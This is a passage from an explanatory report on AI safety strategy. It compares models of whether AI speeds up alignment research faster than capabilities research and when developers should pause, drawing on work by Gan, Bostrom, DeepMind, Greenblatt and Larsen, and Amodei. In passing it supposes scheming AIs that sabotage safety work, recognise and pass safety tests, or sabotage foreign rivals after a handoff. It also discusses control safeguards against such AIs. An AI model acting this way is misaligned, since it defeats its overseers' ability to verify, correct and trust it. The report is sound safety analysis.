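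Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that level, the year of learning produces 1.96 units of knowledge and the replay another 2.78, for a total of 4.74. The final model's state hazard alone would require only 4.05 units. But the developer reaches the last milestone at full pace, so the step hazard doubles the danger there, and researchers need enough extra knowledge to halve it. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

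With productivity at 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. At the fitted productivity it leaves 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. To do this, it gives customers nothing for 30 months, which costs 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If a regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a cheaper version with 7.5 months of learning would be enough. It would cost 4.1% of that value and leave an 8% risk.

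The low risk comes from the policy, not the ceiling itself. A developer that kept the hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a total risk of 77%.

Learn-then-replay would suit a developer worried about scheming, because the long stop comes at the Automated Coder, the weakest AI in the model and the one developers are most likely to be able to trust. It can also help least with safety research. The base case ignores this disadvantage by assuming that safety researchers get the same yield at every level of capability.

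### When AI speeds up safety research too

Gan also runs versions in which the safety yield rises with capability, tripling by the end. At full speed, the developer then finishes with 2.13 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55, an increase of only 37%, because most of the improvement in yield comes in the last three months, when there is little time to use it.

Learn-then-replay barely benefits either, because so much of its learning happens before the yield has risen. The minimum productivity it needs falls only from 0.69 to 0.64. The level below which Gan can prove that every policy fails drops much further, from 0.57 to 0.22, because his proof assumes that researchers could work at the highest yield from the first day. This greatly widens the range in which nobody knows whether any policy succeeds.

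Learning early works less well if what researchers learn stops being useful as capability rises. If half of it stops being useful as capability goes from 0 to 1, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, more than the fitted value. Safety methods developed on today's weaker models might well stop working on more capable ones.

The figures in this paragraph are this report's arithmetic, not Gan's. At full speed, the developer ends the base case with 1.55 units of safety knowledge but needs 4.74 to stay under the ceiling at the last milestone. Safety research would have to be about three times as productive throughout, while capabilities advanced at the same pace. The chance of catastrophe at full speed would then be about 11%.

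The same numbers can be put into the earlier condition, a/c ≥ R/D. R is the 55 months of safety research needed to produce 4.74 units at the usual monthly yield. D is the 81 months it would take to cross the whole capability range if capability research stayed at the pace it has when the Automated Coder arrives. The required ratio is therefore 55/81, or 0.68. In the base case, researchers get only 18 months of safety work done while capabilities advance by 81 months' worth, so a/c is 0.22.

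A ratio below one is enough here because the range is so wide compared with the work required. The base case still falls far short because only capability research accelerates. The next table shows what happens if safety research accelerates too. It keeps the base case's underlying dangers fixed, whereas Gan's rising-yield versions rescale them so that full speed always carries a 75% risk.

| Rise in safety yield over the takeoff period | Safety knowledge at the end | Average ratio | Chance of catastrophe at full speed |
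|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 1.55 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 3 times | 2.13 | 0.31 | 61% |
| 10 times | 3.34 | 0.48 | 41% |
| 28 times, in step with capability research | 6.97 | 1 | 16% |

In the third row, AI makes safety and capability research each ten times as productive. This still isn't enough to meet the ceiling, because capability research also gains from the growing supply of chips, while safety research in Gan's base case depends only on what share of the chips it gets. Only the last row supplies the 4.74 units without delay.

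So the grim result at full speed depends heavily on the assumption that AI gives safety researchers no extra help. If AI helped both kinds of research equally, and both gained equally from more computing power, the same scenario would be far less dangerous even without a pause. However, the ratios use the arrival of the Automated Coder as the baseline for speedups, not a world without AI. If capability research has already pulled ahead by then, the ratio over the whole history of AI assistance would be lower.

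### When an extra month is worth most

Gan's model also gives a value to each month of pause, which he writes as

value of a month = m × A − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge researchers gain per month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of operating the current model during a pause. At the Automated Coder milestone, w is tiny and all the hazard lies ahead, so a month's pause at the usual safety share removes 0.117 from a total hazard of 1.386. The value of a month's pause shrinks as the takeoff goes on and turns negative after 15.9 months, because by then the current model is dangerous to operate and less future hazard remains to be reduced.

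In the base case, the best time to start a 12-month pause is immediately, if safety research also gets the computing power freed from capability research. Starting then cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Tripling the safety yield over the takeoff period doesn't change the best starting date, and losing half of the knowledge along the way moves it only to month 2.1. With both changes, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

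Gan's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which draws a different conclusion about timing. It cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. It criticises fixed limits on research computing power because they add time mostly while capabilities are still low.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Gan estimated the safety yield. The AI Futures Project guessed that risk assessors with the power to hold companies back could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan models the assessors' whole effect as a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant, and calculates how productive safety research must be for that pause to lower the risk this much. This gives the 8.3% a month in his base case. But the AI Futures Project expected some of the benefit to come from more time with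 capable AIs, and from other measures such as safer designs and withdrawing misbehaving models from use. Gan attributes all of the benefit to early research, so his finding that early research works well follows partly from that assumption.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes the opposite, that safety research is most productive just after AGI arrives. Progress is fastest for the first weeks or months, then slower but still fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its pre-AGI rate for several years before becoming very slow. Bostrom calls the early gains a "safety windfall". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for months or a few years, and in some it is worth hurrying towards AGI to reach the productive period sooner.

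His simplest model, in which safety progress is steady, shows what limits the length of the pause. It gives

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch now and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The other two terms are yearly death rates, m₀ without AGI and m₁ after a successful launch. Bostrom sets them to 1/40 and 1/1,400, since he expects AGI to cure ageing and most diseases. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives a delay of 8 months if research removes 10% of the risk each year, 2.6 years if it removes 50%, and 15 months if it removes 90%. Slow research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research finishes early.

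Gan and Bostrom disagree about timing because they make different assumptions about research and about when the danger arises. In Bostrom's model, any catastrophe happens when developers launch the system, so a finished AGI that nobody has launched adds no risk of its own. He also considers a case in which near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate. In Gan's model, every month with a powerful AI in operation is dangerous, so a late pause can do more harm than good.

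Gan's treatment of danger seems more realistic for an AI that might be scheming, because such an AI could do harm while working as a researcher inside the company, long before any public launch. Bostrom's treatment of research seems more realistic than assuming a constant yield per month, since researchers who can examine the real system should learn more each month. In a model with both features, the late months would be more valuable than in Gan's model and more dangerous than in Bostrom's, and the best moment to pause would depend on whether the value or the danger grew faster.

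Bostrom's version with safety tests depends even more directly on trust. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the system's risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures, which works better than any fixed delay. But a dangerous system that recognised the tests would pass more often than the model assumes, so researchers following this policy would launch too soon.

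Bostrom prefers that a leading developer pause by using up its own lead, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He notes that current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Counting future generations as well could justify much longer delays.

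### How far the numbers can be trusted

The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers its figures only "for the sake of example". Gan likewise calls his inputs judgements rather than estimates. He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10% for a comparable outcome.

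Gan's minimum productivities of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same at lower probabilities only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling didn't change, the developer would need about 2.2 units of safety knowledge instead of 4.74, and safety research would have to be 1.4 times as productive as in the base case instead of three times. (These figures are this report's arithmetic.) Because safety knowledge reduces the danger by halvings, even a large change in the danger has a fairly modest effect on the amount of research required.

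Gan also tries a 36-month takeoff while keeping the full-speed risk at 75%. The minimum productivity falls only slightly, to 0.50 for any policy and 0.59 for learn-then-replay. By the same arithmetic as before, safety research would have to be about twice as productive for the developer to meet the new ceiling at full speed. The longer takeoff doesn't help more because Gan holds the overall risk fixed, which assumes greater underlying dangers.

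The productivity of safety research is harder to estimate than any of these. Nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the chance of catastrophe, and Gan derived the figure entirely by working backwards from the guessed improvement to 40%. If the true figure is much lower, slowing down can increase total risk. With research a quarter as productive, and the dangers rescaled to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, Gan's simulated developer has to delay by 52 months to stay under the ceiling. Its total risk rises by 20 percentage points because it operates dangerous systems for so long while learning little.

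Rivals appear in the model only as the fixed 12-month deadline. They don't react to what the leader does, and having them close behind doesn't make the leader speed up. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same takeoff model but lets a race among developers determine the pace.

The model also counts all safety research as sound, including work that an AI past the scheming threshold might have sabotaged. At full speed, only about a sixth of the safety knowledge comes from the upper half of the capability range, so losing that portion would reduce the total from 1.55 units to 1.30. In the version where the safety yield rises 28-fold, half of the knowledge comes from the upper half of the range, so a developer relying on that acceleration could lose much more to sabotage.

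## What safety plans assume about the two speedups

In Gan's model, safety research can become sufficient either by speeding up along with capabilities research or by getting extra time while capabilities stand still. Most safety plans rely on one or the other. A plan that lets capabilities keep advancing depends on the speedup ratio, a/c. A plan that pauses near the top of the window depends on the alignment speedup multiplied by the length of the pause. The capabilities speedup then matters mainly because it makes it harder to stop in the right place.

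These plans rarely include a ratio or a total amount of work. The ratios and work totals below are this report's calculations unless the text credits someone else.

### Keeping pace without stopping

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) considers it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop. Developers would then have very little calendar time to notice and react to problems. To keep up, the company may have AI take on more of the safety work.

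The approach also assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. But Shah and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how fast progress could be in calendar time. They plan for the systems that could appear over the next several increases in scale, test their methods as capabilities improve, and leave much stronger systems for later.

In the window model, this approach needs the ratio to be high enough at every step. If one step covers three months of capabilities progress at the unaided pace and AI speeds up both kinds of research tenfold, developers finish the step in nine days and get three months of alignment work done in that time. If making the next system safe took six months of alignment work, they would need a ratio of two.

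A ratio of one gets harder to maintain as the speedup grows, because part of the safety work still has to wait for people. To match a 25-fold speedup in capabilities research, people could do at most 4% of a safety project at their usual pace, and even then AI would have to do the rest instantly. DeepMind's approach partly addresses this by using AI to help people supervise systems more capable than they are. That reduces the human share of the work, but developers then have to trust the AI that does the checking.

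Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, doesn't think this amounts to a plan to have AI do the company's alignment research. In a forum comment, he objected to the common claim that every AI company plans to have AI do its "alignment homework". He compared using AI for research to hiring new employees. A manager hires competent people because there is a lot of work to do, but nobody would describe the manager's plan as hiring people and having them do the work. As far as he recalled, the paper's section on misalignment doesn't discuss AI-driven alignment research. The idea appears in the background assumptions, mostly to argue that AI-driven safety work could match a substantial acceleration in AI-driven capabilities work.

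Shah also thinks that several of the paper's methods, such as AI-assisted oversight and the study of models' internal workings, could scale quite far. His personal strategy is to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He accepts that at some point methods tested on AIs that can't take over must work on AIs that can. But he considers the gap between those two kinds of AI much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3, a Google model from late 2025, and superintelligence.

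His account shows that DeepMind didn't build its approach around automated alignment research, but the assumption can still matter. If capabilities research sped up tenfold and safety research didn't speed up at all, a safety team would have a tenth of the time to study each new system, whatever methods it used. The assumption matters a great deal in the runaway scenario it was written for, though little if progress stays near its old pace.

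One reply to Shah asked him to imagine 10,000 copies of a new employee who thinks 50 times as fast as everyone else. Putting some of the copies in charge of hiring would speed up the work, but if they were bad choices, they might hire more people like themselves before anyone noticed. Shah was not convinced that thinking 50 times as fast makes a huge difference compared with having 100 times as many employees, which some organisations already manage. Thinking speed could matter more for alignment research than he allows, because extra workers don't shorten work that has to be done in sequence or give the people checking it more time.

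### Pausing just before a handoff

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote an alignment roadmap in 2026 that doesn't require alignment research to keep pace with capabilities research all the way. It supplements *AI 2040*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence, but covers a less fortunate situation, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and is willing to give up several months of that lead for safety. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and warn that even if a company follows it, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

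The first phase, preparation, ends when AI speeds up the labour in AI research and development more than threefold, or can do virtually all of the job that a reasonably senior research engineer did in early 2025. On this view, AI becomes very useful for safety research at about the same point that scheming becomes a serious concern. The company therefore relies on *control*, meaning safeguards designed to prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is scheming.

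In the second phase, the company keeps advancing capabilities while AI works on safety. The company then pauses, uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy, and hands over to it. The company has to keep some of the lead for after the handoff, because the AIs will need time to make their own successors safe.

The ratio still matters during the second phase. Greenblatt estimates that safety research will go about 3 times as fast on average while the speedup in capabilities research climbs from 3 to 15. In one estimate, he raises the capabilities speedup to the power of 0.6 to get the safety speedup, which gives about 1.9 at the start of the phase and 5.1 at the end. Safety research gets the smaller boost because its problems are more confused and its results are harder to check. But it probably gains more than capabilities research does from extra labour, as opposed to extra computing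 power.

These figures don't give a ratio directly, because the speedup from 3 to 15 appears to describe labour, not progress. The geometric mean of 3 and 15 is about 6.7. Greenblatt earlier estimated that Anthropic staff who were 4 times as productive made overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. This suggests that a labour speedup of 6.7 would make capabilities advance about 2.2 times as fast.

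The threefold speedup in safety research could also refer to labour. If safety research turned extra labour into progress at the same rate as capabilities research, it would go only about 1.6 times as fast, a ratio of about 0.7. If the threefold figure refers to progress, the ratio is about 1.4. A range of capability that took a year to cross at the old pace would therefore contain between 9 and 17 months of alignment work, so Greenblatt's estimate doesn't show which kind of research speeds up more.

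### Why AI research may already be very fast at the pause

Greenblatt and Larsen would pause at the lowest level of general capability sufficient for a handoff. AIs at that level would have to be able to automate both AI research and ongoing technical safety work. They wouldn't have to be aligned yet, since much of the pause is for aligning them. The case for waiting until then is that more capable AIs get more safety work done each month, and that researchers can study a system much like the one they will eventually have to trust.

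AIs reach this level only when they are good enough at every skill it requires. Suppose their weakest skill is conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a smarter system is safe. Nobody can score an answer to that question quickly, so developers have trouble training AI to answer it well. Coding and running experiments are much easier to score, and capabilities research depends heavily on them. If developers improve general capabilities until AIs are good enough at conceptual research, the same AIs may by then be far better than people at the skills that speed up capabilities research.

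Larsen puts the speedup of AI research and development at this point between 5 and 100 times, with 80% confidence, though he says he is very unsure. If a company stopped two weeks late, it would overshoot by 10 weeks of progress at the old pace if capabilities were advancing 5 times as fast, and by nearly four years if they were advancing 100 times as fast. Limits on computing power would reduce both figures, but at the higher speed the company would still need very precise measurements of a skill that is hard to measure.

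Training AIs specifically in conceptual research could make a handoff possible at a lower level of general capability. The company could then pause earlier, with AIs that are less able to scheme. But Greenblatt and Larsen point out that such training is capabilities research and might accelerate progress, so they would do it only with care.

How much safety work the company can do during the pause depends on the speedup in safety research and on the company's lead. The table applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6 to Larsen's range and assumes the company saves one month of its lead for after the handoff. The middle column uses a capabilities research speedup of 22, the geometric mean of 5 and 100.

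| Lead | Pause | Work if safety research goes 2.6 times as fast | 6.5 times as fast | 16 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | None | None | None |
| 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 13 months | 2.6 years |
| 6 months | 5 months | 13 months | 2.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 11 months | 2.4 years | 5.9 years | 14.5 years |

A company with a three-month lead gets less than three years of work from the pause even in the best column. A twelve-month lead could provide nearly fifteen years of work, but it could also provide less than two and a half.

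The figures are probably too high. If they describe labour, and safety research responds to extra labour as weakly as capabilities research does, the middle entry for a six-month lead falls from 2.7 years to about 11 months. Greenblatt also expects safety research to lag further behind once AI passes the level of a superhuman coder, because the AIs become harder to control and it becomes harder to get their best work out of them. A company that paused could offset some of this by giving safety researchers the computing power it had been using for capabilities.

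The company may also gain only a limited amount from smarter AI while it still checks the work. Greenblatt and Larsen think people's ability to understand the research will probably limit the pace of progress by then. More capable AIs would have to wait for people to understand the work the AIs had already done.

One sympathetic reader of the roadmap tried to estimate the speedup needed. If the company had to fit 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress into three months, AI would have to make the work go 100 to 500 times as fast. The reader guessed that AI working under human supervision might make it go ten times as fast, which would fit only two and a half years of work into the three months. These are guesses about an unknown amount of work, but they show why someone who believes R is large would want to stop checking most of the work and defer to the AIs.

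Greenblatt and Larsen would allow the pause to come earlier or later than this level. If control would fail before AI became capable enough for a handoff, the company could pause earlier, though in their scenario they would usually accept some risk of losing control to have more time near the handoff. If rivals progress mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, an early slowdown has little downside, since it slows the rivals too. If researchers already had strong reasons to think that more capable AIs wouldn't scheme, it might be worth going further before the handoff. They expect that in practice companies will advance capabilities too quickly and hand over too late, out of a mistaken wish to stay involved.

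### The cost of staying aligned after a handoff

After the handoff, AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, and capabilities start advancing again. The plan again depends on the balance between the two kinds of research, but the AIs now decide how much effort to put into each.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt proposes a measure of how difficult this stage will be. He uses "deference-goodness" for improvements, other than general gains in capability, that make an AI more suitable for a handoff. They include better judgement on questions where there is little feedback, and a sincere effort to do what people want on work that nobody can check. He hopes that AIs that start out good enough in these ways will make their successors better still.

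The *deference-goodness tax* is the effort needed to keep AIs good enough as they become more capable, as a fraction of the effort spent on capabilities. Greenblatt says it could be negligible if, before the handoff, researchers found methods that worked at every level of capability. It could also be far above 100%. For example, the AIs might have to put ten times as much effort into staying trustworthy as into becoming more capable. He expects the tax to change as capabilities grow and eventually to become small, partly because thinking will become plentiful relative to computing power for experiments, which he expects to help deference-goodness more than capabilities.

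If AIs have a fixed amount of computing power to divide between the two kinds of work, the extra time they need is the tax multiplied by the time the capabilities work would take alone. For example, if the capabilities work would take three months alone, the extra time is three months multiplied by the tax.

| Deference-goodness tax | Share of effort that keeps AIs trustworthy | Extra time needed |
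|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9 days |
| 33% | 25% | 1 month |
| 100% | 50% | 3 months |
| 1,000% | 91% | 30 months |

This tax is much like R/D in the window model, because both compare the alignment work required with the capabilities progress it has to accompany. A tax of 1,000% corresponds to a required ratio of ten. AIs in charge of the research could meet that requirement by letting capabilities advance very slowly, but only if they had a large lead or their rivals were also slow.

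Greenblatt guesses that AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, if the handoff began well. In the table, a month's lead covers a tax of up to 33%. If the capabilities work took a year by itself, a month would cover a tax of only about 8%. But AIs might manage with a shorter lead, because they could gain time by arguing for new policies, reaching agreements with other countries or sabotaging foreign rivals. They could also share their alignment methods with other developers.

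The 90% guess assumes that the first AIs in charge are not scheming. Redwood Research's essay treats scheming as a separate problem, but acknowledges that it accounts for much of the difficulty. The guess therefore applies to companies that have already solved one of the hardest parts, and is not an estimate of the whole plan's chance of success.

Concern about scheming is also a reason to hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to supervise. Greenblatt suggests that AIs comparable to top human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people, so waiting for smarter ones may gain little speed and add a lot of risk.

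### What a longer lead saves

The roadmap's scenario is one of several that *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes in order of decreasing political support for safety. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation to create about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, a slightly narrower range than the roadmap's one to twelve.

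Plan D is for a company whose leaders give safety little support. A small internal team uses whatever computing power it can get to do safety research with AI and prepare for a handoff that might be safe. In Plan E, almost nobody at the company is working on the problem, and the main task is to create the will to do so.

Greenblatt's lead times can also show how much AI would have to speed up safety research, assuming the research would take ten years without AI and must all happen during the lead.

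| Plan | Lead for safety work | Speedup needed for ten years of work | Work done with a threefold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 1 | 30 years |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 3.3 to 10 | 3 to 9 years |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 13 to 60 | 6 to 27 months |

Under Plan A, people could finish the job without AI. Under Plan C, even a company at the upper end of the range would need a thirteenfold speedup, which is near the top of the range in the previous calculation. The table makes the plans look slightly easier than they are because it sets aside no time after a handoff.

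A Plan D team can't count on a pause, so it depends mostly on the speedup ratio, and it may also be short of computing power. Gan's model starts from a company that gives safety research 5% of its computing power. If a Plan D team got only 1%, and its progress scaled with the square root of computing power, its research would go about 45% as fast, and the speedup ratio would fall by the same proportion. Better AI wouldn't make up for this if the capabilities teams got it too.

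Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Time explains only part of the difference, since Plan A also involves much more investment in safety. His 75% matches the figure the AI Futures Project used in its example of a full-speed takeoff, but both numbers are judgements, and they aren't independent evidence because he has worked closely with that group.

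In Gan's model, at the productivity he fitted, reducing a 75% risk to 7% would take about 34 months of safety research at the usual share of computing power, if researchers could finish it before the danger began. Plan A provides more than three times as long. Either Greenblatt expects less from each month of research than Gan does, or he thinks some of the risk will remain however much research people do.

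*AI 2040* develops its own Plan A in detail. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without this intervention. Under the plan, capabilities keep advancing until the mid-2030s, when developers pause at top-expert-dominating AI and put large numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

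If the pause ran from 2035 to 2040, a 6.5-fold speedup in safety research would provide more than 32 years of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, thinks alignment is probably solvable but not in three months, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his views. Even a 16-fold speedup would fit only four years of work into three months, so he would have to believe that the job takes longer than that or that AI will help less. Overall, he expects that the problems won't be solved in time. The plan allows for this by letting the pause continue indefinitely.

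### Amodei's extra year or two

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that investing in safety is no longer enough. He says companies must also slow the improvement of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder says that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from present models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so his case depends less on a huge alignment speedup than the roadmap's late pause does. An extra year or two would provide the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 years of unassisted alignment research if AI made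 the work 1.5 times as fast, and 3 to 6 years if it made the work three times as fast.

Gaining a year or two would require progress to slow substantially. The Indian Express reports that Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned AI agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't equate that with the critical level, but if the two were the same, adding a year to the 6 to 12 months would mean slowing progress to between a third and a half of its current pace, and adding two years would mean slowing it to between a fifth and a third.

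He proposes three steps towards this. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate globally. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Until there is an agreement with China, the lead over Chinese developers therefore limits how much time his plan can gain.

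Anthropic has since made its own first commitment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this commitment from Amodei's second essay, published at the end of November. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit.

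A two-week wait per model is much shorter than a year or two. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, Anthropic would have to release 26 such models to gain a year. Häggström assumes six generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Over those six generations, the waits would add up to 12 weeks, enough for about eight months' worth of alignment work with a threefold speedup. The real gain would be smaller, because Anthropic could continue capabilities research with its older models during each wait. Häggström considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. It could still have some value as a test of whether a company can keep its best model out of capabilities research, which the pause plans also require.

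Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the whole request is too small, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He doesn't believe that people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping. If that help made alignment research three times as fast, his view would imply that R is more than six years.

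Amodei seems to expect less work to be needed. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets him as believing that careful execution and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. On that view, many failures come from companies doing badly what they already know how to do well, and a year of more careful work could fix a lot of them. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a year is far less likely to be enough. The two sides disagree more about R than about how much AI can speed up the research.

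### Pausing early or late

The later developers pause, the more AI can help them during each month of the pause. But some people who want a pause as soon as possible argue that stopping at human-level AI would be much harder than stopping now. An AI that could do most people's jobs would be enormously valuable, so companies and investors would have a stronger reason to keep going. An AI good enough to speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more, because capabilities improvements are easier to measure. Research that once took a large team of experts might then take one person with access to the latest model, which would make violations of the pause harder to detect.

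They also doubt that a company would judge the danger fairly at the last moment. Stopping would certainly cost the company profit, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway. Disaster would be only a possibility, and the people deciding would be under great pressure to believe it was unlikely. AI might also have changed society so much by then that an agreement designed for today's world would no longer work.

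Advocates of an early pause acknowledge an important argument for pausing later. Much of the public already dislikes AI, and large job losses could create far more support for a pause, which might outweigh the greater commercial incentive to continue.

Politics is already an obstacle to a slowdown, because the companies that publicly support one need the cooperation of governments that have refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China dismissed the proposal as a way of holding China back. These refusals are weak evidence about whether a later pause would be harder, since more dangerous systems might change either government's mind.

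The main objection to an early pause is that it yields less AI-assisted work than a late pause of the same length. Suppose AI makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast now and would make it 6.5 times as fast just before a handoff. A five-month pause just before the handoff would then produce as much research as about 32 months without AI. A pause now would have to last nearly 22 months to match that.

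Early research may also be less relevant. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considers the 2023 call for a pause premature because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so he now supports slowing down at a stage that would still count as early on the roadmap.

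If computer chips keep accumulating during a long early pause, capabilities research can also move faster afterward. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so capabilities research would resume about 3.5 times as fast after a 22-month pause. His learn-then-replay policy avoids this by holding capabilities to their original schedule once research resumes. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed that a long freeze should also reduce chip production and ban research into more efficient chips, so that progress couldn't restart much faster.

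The case for a late pause assumes that developers can pause for only a few months in total and can choose when. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement that could last much longer. If that worked, developers could stop early and still be able to stop again when AI was more useful. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. A single company with a three-month lead and no prospect of an agreement would have only one month left for everything Greenblatt and Larsen want to do later if it paused for two months now.

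## Arguments and ratings on which research speeds up more

Greenblatt's estimates leave open whether AI will speed up alignment research more or less than capabilities research. Others have addressed the question with arguments and judgements, rather than measurements, about what each kind of research involves and how well AI could do it.

### Ten research areas scored on seven factors

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum study from early 2026, forecasts the order in which areas of AI research will become ten times as fast as today. The author expects roughly the same order for any speedup between 2 and 30 times.

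Which kind of research speeds up first could matter a great deal. Suppose capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research stays at its old pace until 2032, much as in one of the study's scenarios. Those two years would bring 20 years' worth of capabilities progress and two years' worth of alignment progress, an alignment-to-capabilities ratio of 0.1. If alignment research got the tenfold speedup two years before capabilities research did, the ratio for those two years would be 10.

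The author scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors. A higher score always means AI could speed up the work more easily. To choose the scores, the author skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area, and had a Claude model rate ten papers per area for how much insight they required. The author then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own scores. The author's judgement counts for five eighths of each final score and the AI systems' for three eighths. Each area's result is a weighted average of its scores on the seven factors.

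| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) | 7.35 |
| Control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) | 5.53 | Data generation and selection | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI) | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
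| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is the exception because its experiments need so much computing power.

The published scores and weights also show how much each factor contributes to the gap of 1.24 points between the averages.

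| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
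| Need for labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

Feedback quality is the factor that most favours capabilities research, because work that is easier to score is easier to train AI to do. Companies also expect to profit from better training methods, so they will devote more staff time and computing power to automating research on them. This economic incentive has the second-largest difference in raw scores, after scheming, but the author gives it little weight.

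Computing power is the only factor that favours safety research, and it nearly cancels the effect of feedback. In the window model, this advantage corresponds to a higher labour exponent for alignment research. The remaining gap comes mostly from the smaller factors, so it is fairly sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink it from 1.24 points to 0.14.

On the other hand, adding the factors may make safety research look easier to speed up than it is. Alignment theory gets the maximum 10 for computing power because it needs almost none, which makes up for its score of 1.4 on feedback. But needing little computing power hardly helps if nobody can tell good theory from bad. Multiplying the factors instead, as a weighted geometric mean, gives averages of about 4.6 for safety and 6.2 for capabilities, which widens the gap to about 1.6.

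### Objections to the scores

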